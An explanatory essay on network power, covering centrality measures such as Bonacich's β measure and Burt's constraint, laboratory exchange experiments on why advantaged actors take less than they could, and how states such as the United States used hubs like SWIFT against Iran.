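Stephen Borgatti argued in *Centrality and network flow* (2005) that a centrality measure gives wrong results for flows it wasn't designed for. For example, a parcel takes a direct route and the sender no longer has it, while a rumor wanders and everyone who passes it on still knows it. In the 24-point game, nothing travels from A to E, so it isn't clear why the distance between them should matter.

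Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, describes more than 400 centrality measures and argues that none captures importance in every network. Proposing a new measure therefore requires a reason to think it fits the process under study, as well as a plausible ranking.

### When well-connected partners help

Suppose a woman looking for a job asks two friends whether they have heard of any openings. She is better off if her friends know many people, because they hear about more jobs and lose nothing by telling her. *Bartering integer commodities with exogenous prices* (2014) argues more generally that when actors exchange information, an actor's success should rise with that of its neighbors, because several people can have the same information at once.

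Now suppose she wants to sell her car, and these two friends are the only possible buyers. If they know many other people with cars for sale, they can turn her down, so she would get a better price if they knew no other sellers. Their connections helped her find a job but weaken her position here, because a friend who buys someone else's car won't buy hers.

There is good evidence that position matters for spreading information. *Gossip*, a study of 33 Indian villages, uses a measure called diffusion centrality, which predicts how far news will spread if it starts with a given person. Villagers could accurately name the people who scored high on it. These weren't simply the people with many friends or in powerful positions, so the ability to spread news was not the same as power.

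### Adding or subtracting a neighbor's strength

Cook and colleagues had suggested that centrality might predict power under one type of connection but not the other. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, turned this idea into a formula that covers both:

c = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1

Here c is the list of scores, and R is a table with a 1 for every pair of actors with a tie and a 0 for every other pair. R1 lists the number of ties each actor has, I is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1), and α only sets the scale. An equivalent rule that is easier to use gives each tie a value of α plus β times the partner's score, and an actor's score is the sum of its ties' values.

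If β is positive, a partner's strength adds to the actor's own score. If β is negative, it subtracts from it. With α = 1, the five-line gives:

| β | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 1.51 | 0.55 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, C's two partners each score 14, so each of C's ties is worth 1 + 7 = 8 and C has the highest score, 16. At β = −0.5, C's partners each score 2, so each of C's ties is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and C scores 0. B's partners both score 0, so each of B's ties is worth 1 and B scores 2. This matches the laboratory finding that B and D have the advantage.

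A positive β can also be read as the probability that anyone who receives a message passes it to each contact. An actor's score is then the expected number of messages the actor sets off. A negative β can't be a probability, so it only describes how strongly a partner's alternatives lower an actor's score.

The size of β determines how much distant ties matter, and it has a limit. The formula adds up all the walks that start from an actor, including those that go back and forth, and multiplies their weight by β for every extra step. In the five-line, C has 2 walks of one step, 4 of two steps, 6 of three and 12 of four. The number triples every two steps, so the total stays finite only if 3β² is less than 1, which puts β between about −0.577 and 0.577. In general, β must be smaller in size than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of R, which measures how fast the number of walks grows. The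 limit is about 0.46 for the stem, so even −0.5 is out of range there. Software may not warn that β is out of range. At β = 0.6, the formula still gives C in the five-line a score of −55.

With a negative β, Bonacich's measure counts walks of even length against an actor. The Graph-theoretic Power Index also subtracts even paths, but it doesn't count repeated steps. Counting them helps Bonacich's measure in the four-line, where the index ties all four positions. At β = −0.5, Bonacich's scores for A, B, C and D are 0.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4, which correctly puts B and C ahead. But the scores only rank the positions. B's score is three times A's, while B actually earns only about 30% more.

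### Who chooses β?

An analyst can sometimes change which position ranks as more powerful by choosing a different β. In the 1983 experiment, B earned 15.43 points per deal with A but 13.97 per deal with C, so C seems to have been in a better position than A. In the table, C ranks above A at β = −0.3 and ties with A at −0.5. At more negative values, C ranks below A.

Bonacich replied that centrality is ambiguous, because having strong partners helps in some situations and hurts in others. This is a good defense of the sign of β, which the analyst can determine before seeing any results by asking whether one deal helps or prevents another. But it doesn't settle the size of β, such as whether to use −0.3 or −0.5. Bonacich also suggested comparing networks using whatever value of β fits best, but an analyst who does so needs new data to test the prediction.

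The choice of β often makes little difference. In *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, Rodan compared scores from the two ends of the allowed range in four real networks. The correlation was above 0.98 for a group of society women in the American South and for international trade, but only 0.69 for the network around Cosimo de' Medici in Renaissance Florence, which had fewer ties and longer distances. In simulated networks, long chains and actors with a single partner also made the choice matter more.

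This is only partly reassuring. Two scores that both mainly reflect how many ties people have can agree even if neither measures power well. Rodan recommended including the two extremes, and degree if necessary, as separate variables in a statistical model instead of searching for a β in between. A researcher could then check whether cooperative or competitive position is related to, say, salaries.

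One of the 1983 networks has a central actor with three partners, each of whom has one other partner at the end of a branch. The center's three partners made the most profit in a computer simulation, but Bonacich's measure ranks the center first at every allowed β. This happens because each person's partners have, in total, twice as many ties as that person does, so taking partners into account never changes the ranking. Bonacich solved this by letting the end positions contribute to their partners' scores but not the reverse, and admitted that the solution was ad hoc.

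### What the map leaves out

Bonacich warned that the measure omits the value of what people offer. Suppose B in the three-line can share 24 points with A but only 8 with C. The map of ties is the same, so B still scores 2 and the others score zero. But B could get at most 8 points from C, so A can hold out for an even split. An analyst who knows the value of each tie can partly fix this by entering that value in R instead of a 1.

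Missing ties are harder to fix. In Bonacich's calculation, a line means that two people could make a deal, but many maps of real networks record only the deals people made. If A always deals with B in the four-line, and C with D, a map of those deals would show two separate pairs, and all four people would have equal scores. It would miss the tie between B and C, which gives both of them their advantage even though they never use it. Similarly, a hospital that buys all its gloves from one supplier may look dependent on it, even though an unused offer from a rival keeps the price down.

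Leaving people out of the map can reverse the ranking. If a researcher surveys only B, C and D in the five-line, the map becomes a three-line with C in the middle. At β = −0.5, C then scores 2 while B and D score 0, because the map omits the two people who depend on B and D. Analysts who limit a map to one industry or country run the same risk.

A well-connected position in the whole network may also matter less than a strong position in one part of it. Bonacich described a study he and William Roy did of American railroads around 1900, which measured ties through shared directors. The most central railroads were not especially important, because power lay in separate groups of firms and the railroads between these groups were on the edge of all of them. The study used a different measure, but the result resembles what one would expect with a negative β.

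### Structural holes

The sociologist Ronald Burt argued in *Structural Holes* (1992) that an actor standing between people who aren't connected to each other gains both information and control. Burt called the gap between those people a structural hole.

The information benefit comes from hearing different things from different people. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) argued that people within a group tend to think alike, so someone with contacts in several groups knows more alternatives. The control benefit is closer to Emerson's theory. *Network Effects Research* (2021) gives the example of a seller who gets a higher price by playing two bidders against each other. Burt called this person the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices".

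Burt's usual measure is constraint, which is low when an actor has many contacts who are not tied to each other. For each contact, researchers take the share of the actor's ties that goes to that contact, add the share that reaches the contact indirectly through others, and square the sum. Constraint is the total of these squares. In the three-line, B's constraint is ½² + ½² = 0.5. If A and C also had a tie, the sum for each contact would be ½ + ¼ = ¾ before squaring, and B's constraint would rise to 1.125.

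In the five-line, however, B, C and D all have a constraint of 0.5. Each has two contacts who don't know each other, and the measure doesn't reflect that C's contacts can deal with someone else while A and E cannot. A hole between two contacts is therefore weak evidence of bargaining power unless those contacts also lack other options.

*Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* lists studies that relate constraint to patents, promotion, pay and firm performance. These studies suggest that some network positions are valuable, but a manager between two departments might earn more either by combining their ideas or by bargaining harder with them. A correlation with pay can't show which it was, so it shouldn't count as direct support for a theory of power.

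### Power as the inverse of a neighbor's power

Bozzo and Franceschet (2015), in *A theory on power in networks*, proposed a measure that doesn't require choosing β. An actor's power is the sum of the reciprocals of its partners' powers, so a partner with a power of 0.5 adds 2, while a partner with a power of 4 adds only 0.25.

This definition has no exact solution for any of the four small networks. In the four-line, A's power would be 1 divided by B's, so A would contribute an amount equal to B's entire power. B's power would then have to equal itself plus C's contribution, which is impossible. Bozzo and Franceschet solve this by giving every actor a weak tie to itself, with a strength of 0.15 in their small examples. Their method therefore requires choosing the strength of these ties instead of β.

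With this adjustment, B comes first or ties for first in each network. The table compares B's scores with the average payoffs from the experiments.

| Network | B's power score | B's observed points out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-line | 3.71 | About 23 |
| Five-line | 2.87 | 17.5 in the first deal of a round |
| Stem | 3.47 | 14.41 from A |
| Four-line | 1.98 | 13.58 from A |

The three lines are in the right order, but the stem scores too high. B's three partners raise the score, although C and D can avoid B by dealing with each other. The stem illustrates Bozzo and Franceschet's warning that scores from different networks need careful comparison. The measure works better within a single network, even the one where Bonacich's measure failed. In that network, the three people between the center and the ends score about 2.27, compared with 1.43 for the center.

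For large networks, *Vulnerability and power on networks* (2013) offers a shortcut that scores a position by adding up 1 divided by each partner's number of ties. The score uses only local information, so it can miss differences in power that depend on the rest of the network. For example, B scores 1.5 in both the four-line and the five-line, although B earns about four points more in the five-line.

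Bozzo and Franceschet also applied their measure to Europe's natural gas pipelines. Germany was both powerful and central. Italy was powerful because it had pipelines to countries with few other connections, such as Tunisia, Libya and Slovenia, but it was not central. Norway ranked second on eigenvector centrality but did not make the top ten for power. These results show how much the choice of measure matters, but Bozzo and Franceschet did not test their measure by comparing the scores with gas prices or contract terms. They also ignored which way the gas flows, so a country with one pipeline may look weak even if its neighbor badly needs its gas.

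### Choosing a measure

The best way to choose a measure is to ask what happens to an actor's other ties when it uses one of them.

If an actor can pass the same thing to everyone, as with news, it makes sense to use a measure that rewards having well-connected partners, such as eigenvector centrality or Bonacich's measure with a positive β. Betweenness is better if traffic must pass through the actor and takes the shortest route. If one deal rules out another, a negative β or Bozzo and Franceschet's measure is appropriate, applied to a map that includes possible deals as well as past ones. In a small network, it's better to work out the possible deals directly.

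If no deal affects the others, the number of ties is a poor indicator of power. A positive β may also be misleading when an actor needs several partners at once, because its bargaining position then depends on which of them it could replace. In a mixed network, such as an AI supply chain, an analyst should therefore separate interchangeable suppliers from those that are all needed before calculating any score.

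## Why do advantaged actors often take less than they could?

People in strong positions usually earn more than their partners, but often much less than their position allows. In the five-line, every stable outcome gives B and D all 24 points, yet they averaged 17.5 in the first deal of a round. In the four-line, a balanced outcome gives B 16 points, but B averaged 13.58 from A.

Some of the shortfall depends on which prediction is used. The basic resistance formula predicts 13.5 points for B in the four-line, so by that standard B isn't holding back, and the rule that ignores weak outside options predicts only 12. In strong-power networks, some of the shortfall also comes from limited time, because even people who want as much as they can get need several rounds to move far from an even split. In weak-power networks, the terms change little over a session.

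Ordinary caution may explain a little more. Suppose A offers B 14 points in the four-line and B considers holding out for 16. If C and D close a deal first, B ends up with 12.5 on average, so holding out raises B's expected earnings only if it works more than 43% of the time. Neuhofer and colleagues report that Buskens and van de Rijt's version of power-dependence theory, which assumes this kind of foresight, predicted earnings better than equal dependence or Friedkin's model, but not as well as the basic resistance formula.

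### Fairness and repeated dealing

Cook and Emerson also looked for social restraints on power in their 1978 experiment, in which deals with one central actor were worth more. At first, participants didn't know what the others were earning. When participants learned how unequal the earnings were, central actors used their power less. They also used it less when they kept returning to the same partner.

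An advantaged actor who isn't generous can still take less than it could by repeatedly dealing with the same partner. If B in the three-line always deals with A, then A has no reason to accept less, even if C offers to. B still has structural power, but uses it only by being willing to switch to C.

The effect of disclosure is harder to interpret, because central actors may have felt they were taking too much, but their partners had also learned about the inequality and could have bargained harder. People also disagree about what is fair. Lawler and Yoon (1995), in *Structural Power and Emotional Processes in Negotiation*, note that stronger negotiators tend to treat their power as a reason to receive more, while weaker ones argue for equal shares. An appeal to fairness may therefore do little to restrain someone who thinks they deserve the larger share.

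There is some evidence that advantaged actors are really willing to share. In a 2011 experiment that Neuhofer and colleagues describe, Thye, Lawler and Yoon studied whether people in competitive networks come to act as a group, for instance by sharing resources against their own interest. People in strong-power positions did this more, perhaps because they had more to spare, while people in weak-power positions did not.

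### Favors instead of binding deals

The 24-point game is a negotiated exchange, in which two people agree on binding terms. In reciprocal exchange, people do things for each other without agreeing on what they'll get in return. For example, one colleague might help another with a spreadsheet and hope for help with a presentation next month. The sociologist Linda Molm and her colleagues argued that people use power differently in these two kinds of exchange.

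Suppose each person in the three-line can do one favor a round, worth 10 points to whoever receives it. A and C each do B a favor every round, and B does one for A and C in alternate rounds. B then receives 20 points a round, while A and C average 5 each. B has the advantage, but A still gets a third of the benefits that pass between A and B. In the bargaining game, A and C have to offer B better terms to avoid exclusion, but here they don't. If B returned favors much less often, A might stop doing favors for B.

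In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999) predicted that people would use less power when they exchanged favors (reciprocal exchange) than when they negotiated. Their laboratory experiment supported the underlying logic but only some of the specific predictions. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, average power use was lower in reciprocal exchange, as predicted. Strong participants also gained more from their more dependent partners when they negotiated, but more from their less dependent partners when they exchanged favors.

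Position still matters when people exchange favors. In *The value of exchange* (2001), Molm, Peterson and Takahashi found that more valuable alternatives increased an actor's power in both forms of exchange. The value of alternatives affected power about as strongly as their availability did.

People also judge the same inequality differently in negotiated and reciprocal exchange. In a negotiation, every extra point for B visibly comes from A, while in reciprocal exchange, a friend who rarely returns favors may just be busy. Molm, Collett and Schaefer (2006), in *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange*, tested this with 40 students, 10 in each of four conditions. All were in a weak position, and their partners were computer programs that produced comparable inequality in every condition. One condition used negotiation, and the other three used reciprocal exchange that resembled negotiation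 to different degrees. The more the exchange resembled negotiation, the more conflict the students saw and the less fair they thought it was.

The students also kept doing favors for unfair partners far more often than they made agreements with them. Reciprocal exchange may therefore reduce inequality while making the inequality that remains easier to put up with. For example, someone who would reject a 16–8 split might spend years helping a colleague who returns half the favors.

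Many real relationships combine negotiation and favors. Two firms with a contract may also help each other when a delivery goes wrong. Molm, Melamed and Whitham found in 2013 that negotiated exchange produced less inequality and more commitment when the relationship also involved reciprocal exchange. Experiments that allow only binding deals may therefore overstate how much people use their power in relationships where they also rely on each other's goodwill.

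### From frequent agreement to commitment

Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon thought that successful deals could change how people feel about a relationship. In their account, two people who depend on each other heavily and about equally reach agreements often. Each agreement makes them feel good, partly because they managed to do something difficult together. They begin to see themselves as a unit and credit the relationship for some of that feeling. They then become committed to it and try to keep it going, even if they have to give something up. Lawler and Yoon called this relational cohesion.

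They tested parts of this chain in two experiments. Two participants represented companies and negotiated the price of a product, and each had another possible partner who was likely to offer worse terms. They negotiated between 8 and 10 times, with up to five rounds of offers each time, and each agreement represented a year's trade. After several "years", they could give each other gifts. Nobody learned how many gifts the other had given until the experiment ended, so a gift could not prompt one in return.

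In Lawler and Yoon's first experiment, people with equal power agreed more often than people with unequal power, which led to more positive feelings and then to more gifts. In the second, greater mutual dependence had the same effects. Power had little or no direct effect on gifts once they accounted for how often people agreed and how they felt. In the first experiment, interest in what might come next helped explain the gifts, but satisfaction with past deals, which depended mostly on how much people had earned, did not.

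In *Commitment in exchange relations* (1996), Lawler and Yoon reported three further experiments. Committed partners stayed despite attractive alternatives, gave each other token gifts and contributed to a joint venture. Lawler and Yoon concluded that good feelings and reduced uncertainty both helped produce commitment.

This chain is seriously limited as an explanation of restraint because it starts with frequent agreement. People agree less often when power is unequal, so the chain should be weakest where one side has the most to exploit. It fits the four-line, where advantages are small, better than the three-line. A later experiment by Lawler, Thye and Yoon points to another limitation. People who dealt with each other only because neither had an alternative had weaker positive feelings and less commitment than people who chose each other, so a customer who stays only because every other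 supplier is worse may feel no loyalty.

Negotiation can also damage a relationship, as Molm's work on conflict suggests. In 2011, the sociologist Ko Kuwabara tried to reconcile the two views by varying how competitive the negotiation was. Cohesion was highest after cooperative negotiation, lower after reciprocal exchange and lowest after competitive negotiation. Negotiating can bring people closer if they don't experience it mainly as a contest.

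### Sticking with a known partner

People may also return to the same partner because they can't tell whether a new one will keep their word. Suppose a buyer reliably gains 14 points by trading with their usual seller. A stranger promises a gain of 18, but there is a 30% chance that the stranger's goods are worthless. The stranger's offer is worth 12.6 points on average, so the buyer should stay with the usual seller.

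In 1994, the sociologist Peter Kollock tested whether uncertainty about quality affects commitment between trading partners by having participants buy and sell goods. In one condition buyers knew the quality of the goods in advance, and in the other, sellers could misrepresent it. Buyers and sellers became more committed to particular partners when quality was uncertain. In 1998, Toshio Yamagishi, Karen Cook and Motoki Watabe reported that uncertainty also increased commitment in experiments in the United States and Japan, particularly among people who generally distrusted others.

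Commitment of this kind protects weaker partners only if the stronger partner also has reason to distrust strangers. A buyer who worries about quality, for example, may keep paying a trusted seller a good price even though others would charge less. But if only the weaker partner faces this uncertainty, it becomes more dependent on its current partner because alternatives it can't trust are worth less, and this can give the stronger partner more leverage.

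### Why people who could punish seldom did

People can use power by withholding something good, as in the cases so far, or by imposing something bad, such as a fine, a public insult or a loss of points. Molm spent ten years studying whether the two work in the same way. *The early research* (Molm, 1997) describes a first phase of five experiments that compared equivalent positions of reward power and punishment power. In a second phase, Molm developed a theory to explain why the results differed.

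People in every position rarely used punishment, even when they had a strong incentive to. *Dependence and risk* (Molm, 1997) notes that punishment always declined before it could change the partner's behavior. These findings contradict Emerson's assumption that anyone with a structural advantage will use it.

Molm's explanation starts from a difference in how people use reward power and punishment power. B can use reward power just by looking for better deals. If B has two partners and spends half the time with C, A gets less from B, even if B has no wish to influence A. To use punishment power, B has to decide to hurt A and do so when A fails to provide something. Molm (1997), in *The structural determination of power use*, tested this explanation by setting up conditions in which an advantage in either kind of power led people to use it. Under those conditions, the two kinds had equivalent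 effects.

Having structural power therefore leads to using it only when people can do so simply by pursuing their ordinary interests. Most of the people who punished had trouble getting rewards in other ways. They punished as a deliberate strategy and could easily stop.

Fear of loss gave actors a good reason to stop punishing. Suppose A gives B 10 points in six of every ten rounds, and B hopes that punishing A's lapses will raise this to eight. B would gain 20 points over ten rounds if this worked, but would lose 60 if A took offense and stopped giving. Punishing is worthwhile only if it has more than a 75% chance of working. If B minds losing points twice as much as failing to gain them, the required chance rises to about 86%.

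Fear of retaliation appears to restrain people from punishing a partner. In experiments where the partner could not retaliate, people punished more, and *The effects of coercion* (Molm, 1997) reports that coercive power became more effective. Norms of fairness and dependence on the partner's rewards also held people back. Someone who badly needs a partner may therefore have the strongest motive to punish and also the most to lose.

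These results apply to fairly specific circumstances. In *A theory of coercion in social exchange* (1997), Molm limits the theory to people who can both reward and punish each other, who exchange without negotiating, and who can't leave or change the network. The theory therefore doesn't cover a blackmailer who gives the victim nothing of value or a robber who will never meet the victim again.

### Unaware, unwilling or afraid

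An advantaged person who takes little may not know about the advantage, may choose not to use it, or may fear what the other side will do. These explanations imply different results when an experimenter changes the rules.

| Why the strong actor takes little | Strong actor learns how unequal earnings are | Weaker actor can no longer retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't see the advantage | Takes more | Takes the same |
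| Sees it and declines | Takes less | Takes the same |
| Fears loss or retaliation | Takes the same | Takes more |

Ignorance is the weakest of the three explanations for a lasting gap. Structural power affects earnings whether or not people know they have it, because rivals who miss a deal come back with better offers. An unaware B may not ask for 20 points in the first round, but can still accept an offer of 20 in the tenth.

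Cook and Emerson's disclosure result fits the idea that people see their advantage and decline to use it, although better-informed partners could also have made them back down. The gifts in Lawler and Yoon's experiments are less ambiguous evidence. Since nobody knew about the gifts until the end, givers had no reason to fear punishment for being stingy or to expect anything in return. But giving away a few tokens is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a strong bargaining position, so the gifts show that people care about their partners but not how much they would give up for them.

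Fear is the best-supported explanation for why people hold back from punishing, because they punished more when Molm removed the threat of retaliation. It is less clear that fear explains restraint in the 24-point game, where a partner can refuse a deal but can't take away points that B has already earned.

This does not show that powerful people are naturally restrained. In *Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation* (Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah, 2012), a senior and a junior player interacted repeatedly, and the senior player could coerce the junior one. Senior players repeatedly tried to exploit junior ones, but succeeded only when the junior players did not fully know how their own effort affected the senior players' earnings. Full information protected the junior players because they could act on it, which suggests that disclosure may do less for people who have no way to resist.

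Longer play can increase the strong actor's share by giving rivals time to undercut each other, or reduce it by giving partners time to become committed. In the three-line, undercutting usually has the larger effect, since B ends up with about 23 points. The sums in these experiments are too small to show what higher stakes would do. Larger sums should make people less fair if they are fair partly because it costs them little, but could make them more careful if they hold back for fear of retaliation, because they would have more to lose.

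### Which restraints apply to organizations?

Firms have often used their power when they could. Gulati and Sytch recount that American carmakers long kept many suppliers to play them off against each other for lower prices. Carmakers also squeezed dependent suppliers for profits in hard times. In one extreme case, they audited weaker suppliers to make sure the suppliers' profits weren't excessive. These firms didn't show the reluctance of Molm's students, perhaps because a firm can buy from a cheaper supplier without having to punish anybody.

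Close relationships seem to restrain some firms. In 1994, Provan and Gassenheimer studied American furniture dealers and their suppliers, and found that powerful suppliers were much less likely to interfere with dealers' profit margins, sales quotas, product lines and territories when the two firms had close, long-term ties. This matches the laboratory findings on commitment, but the researchers did not assign firms to relationships at random, so it may be that suppliers that were already less domineering kept their dealers longer.

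Self-interest could produce the same restraint. Gulati and Sytch expected trust to explain part of the benefit carmakers got from joint dependence, but their results supported only the more practical explanations, joint work and better information. A carmaker may treat a supplier well because it wants the supplier's engineers to report problems early, and that reason disappears once the carmaker no longer needs their help.

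None of these experiments gave a state or a software agent a structural advantage, so they can't show whether either would take less than it could. The language models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, for instance, had no rivals that could replace them. Testing whether such an agent exploits a strong position would require at least a third agent that could be left without a deal.

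## How do states turn hubs in global networks into leverage?

States can gain positional power from networks they neither built nor own. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explained that as global networks grow, money, messages and goods come to pass through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can use it to spy on other countries or pressure them, which Farrell and Newman called weaponized interdependence.

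Farrell and Newman argued that many networks would become more unequal as they grew. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who pioneered the study of interdependence in world politics, had been more optimistic. They thought that dependence between countries was mostly mutual, and that inequalities would shrink as structural holes filled in.

### How a hub forms

Suppose a bank can join a messaging system with 5,000 members or a slightly better one with 50. It will probably join the larger system to reach more banks, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. The operator of a rival system would have to persuade many banks to move at once, since a bank that moved alone would have hardly anyone to exchange messages with.

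SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, grew in this way. It carries payment instructions between banks. In the early 1970s, the bank now called Citibank was developing its own system, and other American and European banks worried about depending on a competitor. To avoid this, a group of them founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016, it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Almost every major bank came to depend on this hub.

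Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, suggested that governments were less wary of these networks because firms and nonprofits had built many of them, whereas a pipeline owned by a foreign state would have caused concern. The United States was also slow to notice its advantage. Treasury officials at first resisted financial sanctions as counterproductive, and the force of those sanctions later surprised them.

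### Watching traffic and cutting it off

The panopticon effect is a state's ability to collect information that passes through a hub. Farrell and Newman named it after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The chokepoint effect is a state's ability to restrict or penalize others' use of a hub.

To use either effect, a state needs both physical or legal authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to exercise that authority. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, for example, but the European Union has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act against SWIFT's users only when its member states agreed.

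The American government first used SWIFT for surveillance. In 1992, an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury concluded that it could legally compel SWIFT to hand over data. SWIFT found this hard to resist, partly because it kept a copy of its records at a data center in Virginia. It secretly gave American investigators data they used to trace terrorist financing. Some European politicians later objected, but the EU's dominant political coalition quietly accepted the program as long as the United States shared what it learned.

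The chokepoint effect came later. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and another 25 Iranian institutions used SWIFT. In January 2012, an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear program. In February, a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government impose sanctions on SWIFT. In March, the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the targeted Iranian institutions. SWIFT disconnected them, which cut off Iran's major banks, including its central bank, from the main international payment system.

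Lifting the ban became one of Iran's priorities in the nuclear negotiations and a key part of the 2015 agreement. This is good evidence that the ban gave other governments something to bargain with. It doesn't show how much the ban contributed to the agreement, because Iran was also under other sanctions.

Farrell and Newman doubted that the United States could have forced the 2012 cutoff against united European opposition. But in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement, SWIFT disconnected key Iranian institutions even though the EU resisted a new cutoff. SWIFT said publicly that it did this to protect the stability of the financial system. American pressure may have been enough without European consent.

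### Why the United States watched the internet but did not close it

About 300 undersea cables carry 97% of internet traffic between continents, and a few American companies handle a large share of the world's data. After 2001, the United States used this position for surveillance. Under the PRISM program, it could compel technology companies to produce records about foreigners. It also collected data in bulk from telecommunications companies such as AT&T, which help run the internet's main routes.

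The United States mostly refrained from cutting other countries off from the internet. Farrell and Newman explained this partly by the second condition. American law and policy had kept online business largely free of government control, so officials had few ways to order companies to exclude anyone. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet would spread democracy and help American firms.

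The contrast with SWIFT supports the theory, because the United States controlled hubs in both networks but used them differently. However, the internet case doesn't show whether the United States lacked suitable institutions for cutting off its rivals or wasn't interested in doing so. If it had wanted to, it might have created the legal powers it needed, as it did for surveillance after 2001.

### A position that somebody else built

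Emerson's theory explains part of what happened to Iran. Iranian banks depended on SWIFT because they needed to send payment messages and had no good alternative. SWIFT did not want to use this advantage. Governments gained the leverage because SWIFT depended on them for its legal right to operate. Emerson's equations can describe both dependences, but they don't include a third party that can order one side to refuse business it would otherwise accept.

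SWIFT also differs from the 24-point game because it can serve every bank that applies. A bank therefore loses access only if someone decides to remove it, which makes exclusion closer to Molm's punishment power.

The network also makes economic pressure harder to escape. Germany's pressure on its neighbors before the Second World War prompted the economist Albert Hirschman to analyze, in 1945, how unequal trade gives one country power over another. The weaker country in such a relationship can look for another trading partner. If the United States and the EU had only closed their own markets to Iran, Iranian banks could have turned to banks elsewhere. Cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT made this harder because banks elsewhere used it too.

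### Combining many threats

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) formally model how a dominant state, or hegemon, gains power by coordinating threats across many economic relations.

Suppose a foreign manufacturer buys parts from one American supplier and software from another. Both sell on credit, and no court can make the manufacturer pay. Its future business is worth 100 if it keeps both suppliers and 70 if it loses either one. Each supplier can safely offer only 30 in credit, because the manufacturer would gain by defaulting on anything larger. If the American government gets both suppliers to stop dealing with anyone who cheats either of them, a default would cost the manufacturer all 100, so the suppliers could safely offer up to 100 between them instead of 60.

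The manufacturer benefits from the extra credit, so the government can demand something in return, such as higher prices or a promise not to buy from a rival country. The manufacturer will agree as long as the demand costs it less than the arrangement is worth. Clayton and colleagues call this limit the participation constraint, and they call the largest cost the hegemon can impose its Micro-Power. They proved that a hegemon is never worse off when it combines every threat it can.

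In this basic version, a firm that refuses keeps its old terms. An extension lets the hegemon cut off firms that refuse, which is closer to how sanctions on Iran's business partners work. The penalties that the United States restored in 2018 applied even to foreign firms with no US presence, and many foreign banks comply with such rules because they value their American business more than the business they must give up.

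The hegemon may also care about effects that its targets ignore. For example, the United States pressed European firms to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. If the equipment is more useful when more firms adopt it, every European firm that stops using it makes it less attractive in countries the United States can't pressure directly. Clayton and colleagues call the value the hegemon gets from such demands its Macro-Power.

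The model assumes that the government can coordinate its firms, as Farrell and Newman's second condition requires. It therefore shows what a well-organized government could gain, and a government whose agencies work against each other would gain less.

### Why the last few percent matter

A simpler model in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, gives a formula for how much a country loses if the hegemon cuts off the goods it controls:

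loss = β ÷ (σ − 1) × log(1 ÷ (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to those goods. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the country can replace one good with another and must be greater than 1. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, describes how output grows as the country uses more inputs. Ω and σ roughly correspond to Emerson's two sources of dependence, motivational investment and availability. If σ rises from 2 to 5, the loss falls by three-quarters.

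Ω has a much larger effect when the controlled share is already high. Raising the share from 5% to 15% adds 0.11 to the logarithm, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 1.10, about ten times as much. A small alternative supplier can therefore remove much of a near-monopolist's leverage.

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) applied similar reasoning to trade data. They estimated that the United States and its partners often control more than 80% or 90% of the financial services available to a target country. They found that finance is an important source of American power, while China's power came almost entirely from manufacturing. These estimates depend on how easily countries can replace one input with another, which is hard to measure for a cutoff that has never happened.

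The same paper gives a selfish reason for a hegemon to show restraint. In its basic model of financial services, countries that expect coercion stop using the hegemon's services and build their own, even though everyone would be better off sharing one large system without coercion. The hegemon can gain power by binding itself to rules that limit its demands, because other countries then stay in its network. Unlike the restraint in laboratory experiments, this restraint doesn't require fairness or affection for a partner.

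### How often does it work?

Drezner doubted that weaponized interdependence was as common or effective as politicians believed. Russia had repeatedly used its gas pipelines to pressure its neighbors, with uneven results. American sanctions had nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminum company Rusal and the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE, an outcome the US government had neither expected nor intended. He also warned that people were calling almost everything "weaponized", including cases that had little to do with networks.

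*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) proposes three tests that would exclude many of these cases. A country or group of close allies must dominate the market, customers must have no short-term substitute, and cutting them off must hurt them much more than it hurts those imposing the cutoff.

American tariffs often give the United States little leverage because it buys only about 13% of the world's imports, so most exporters can sell elsewhere. In 2025, Brazil and China both set records for total exports despite the tariffs. A supplier loses leverage when buyers can make the product themselves. China supplied about three-quarters of American medical mask imports in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Leverage is also limited when each side depends on the other. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States, but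 American refineries, power grids and carmakers rely on Canadian supplies, and the US government exempted most Canadian goods from its 25% tariff.

Even a severe cutoff may not change a government's policy. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticizes a hub-based framework because it explains a target's response by the target's network position instead of its internal politics. The objection seems fair, because the people who suffer from sanctions may not be the ones who decide whether to give in. Iran reached an agreement three years after the 2012 cutoff. After the United States renewed its pressure in 2018, the dispute led to war in February 2026.

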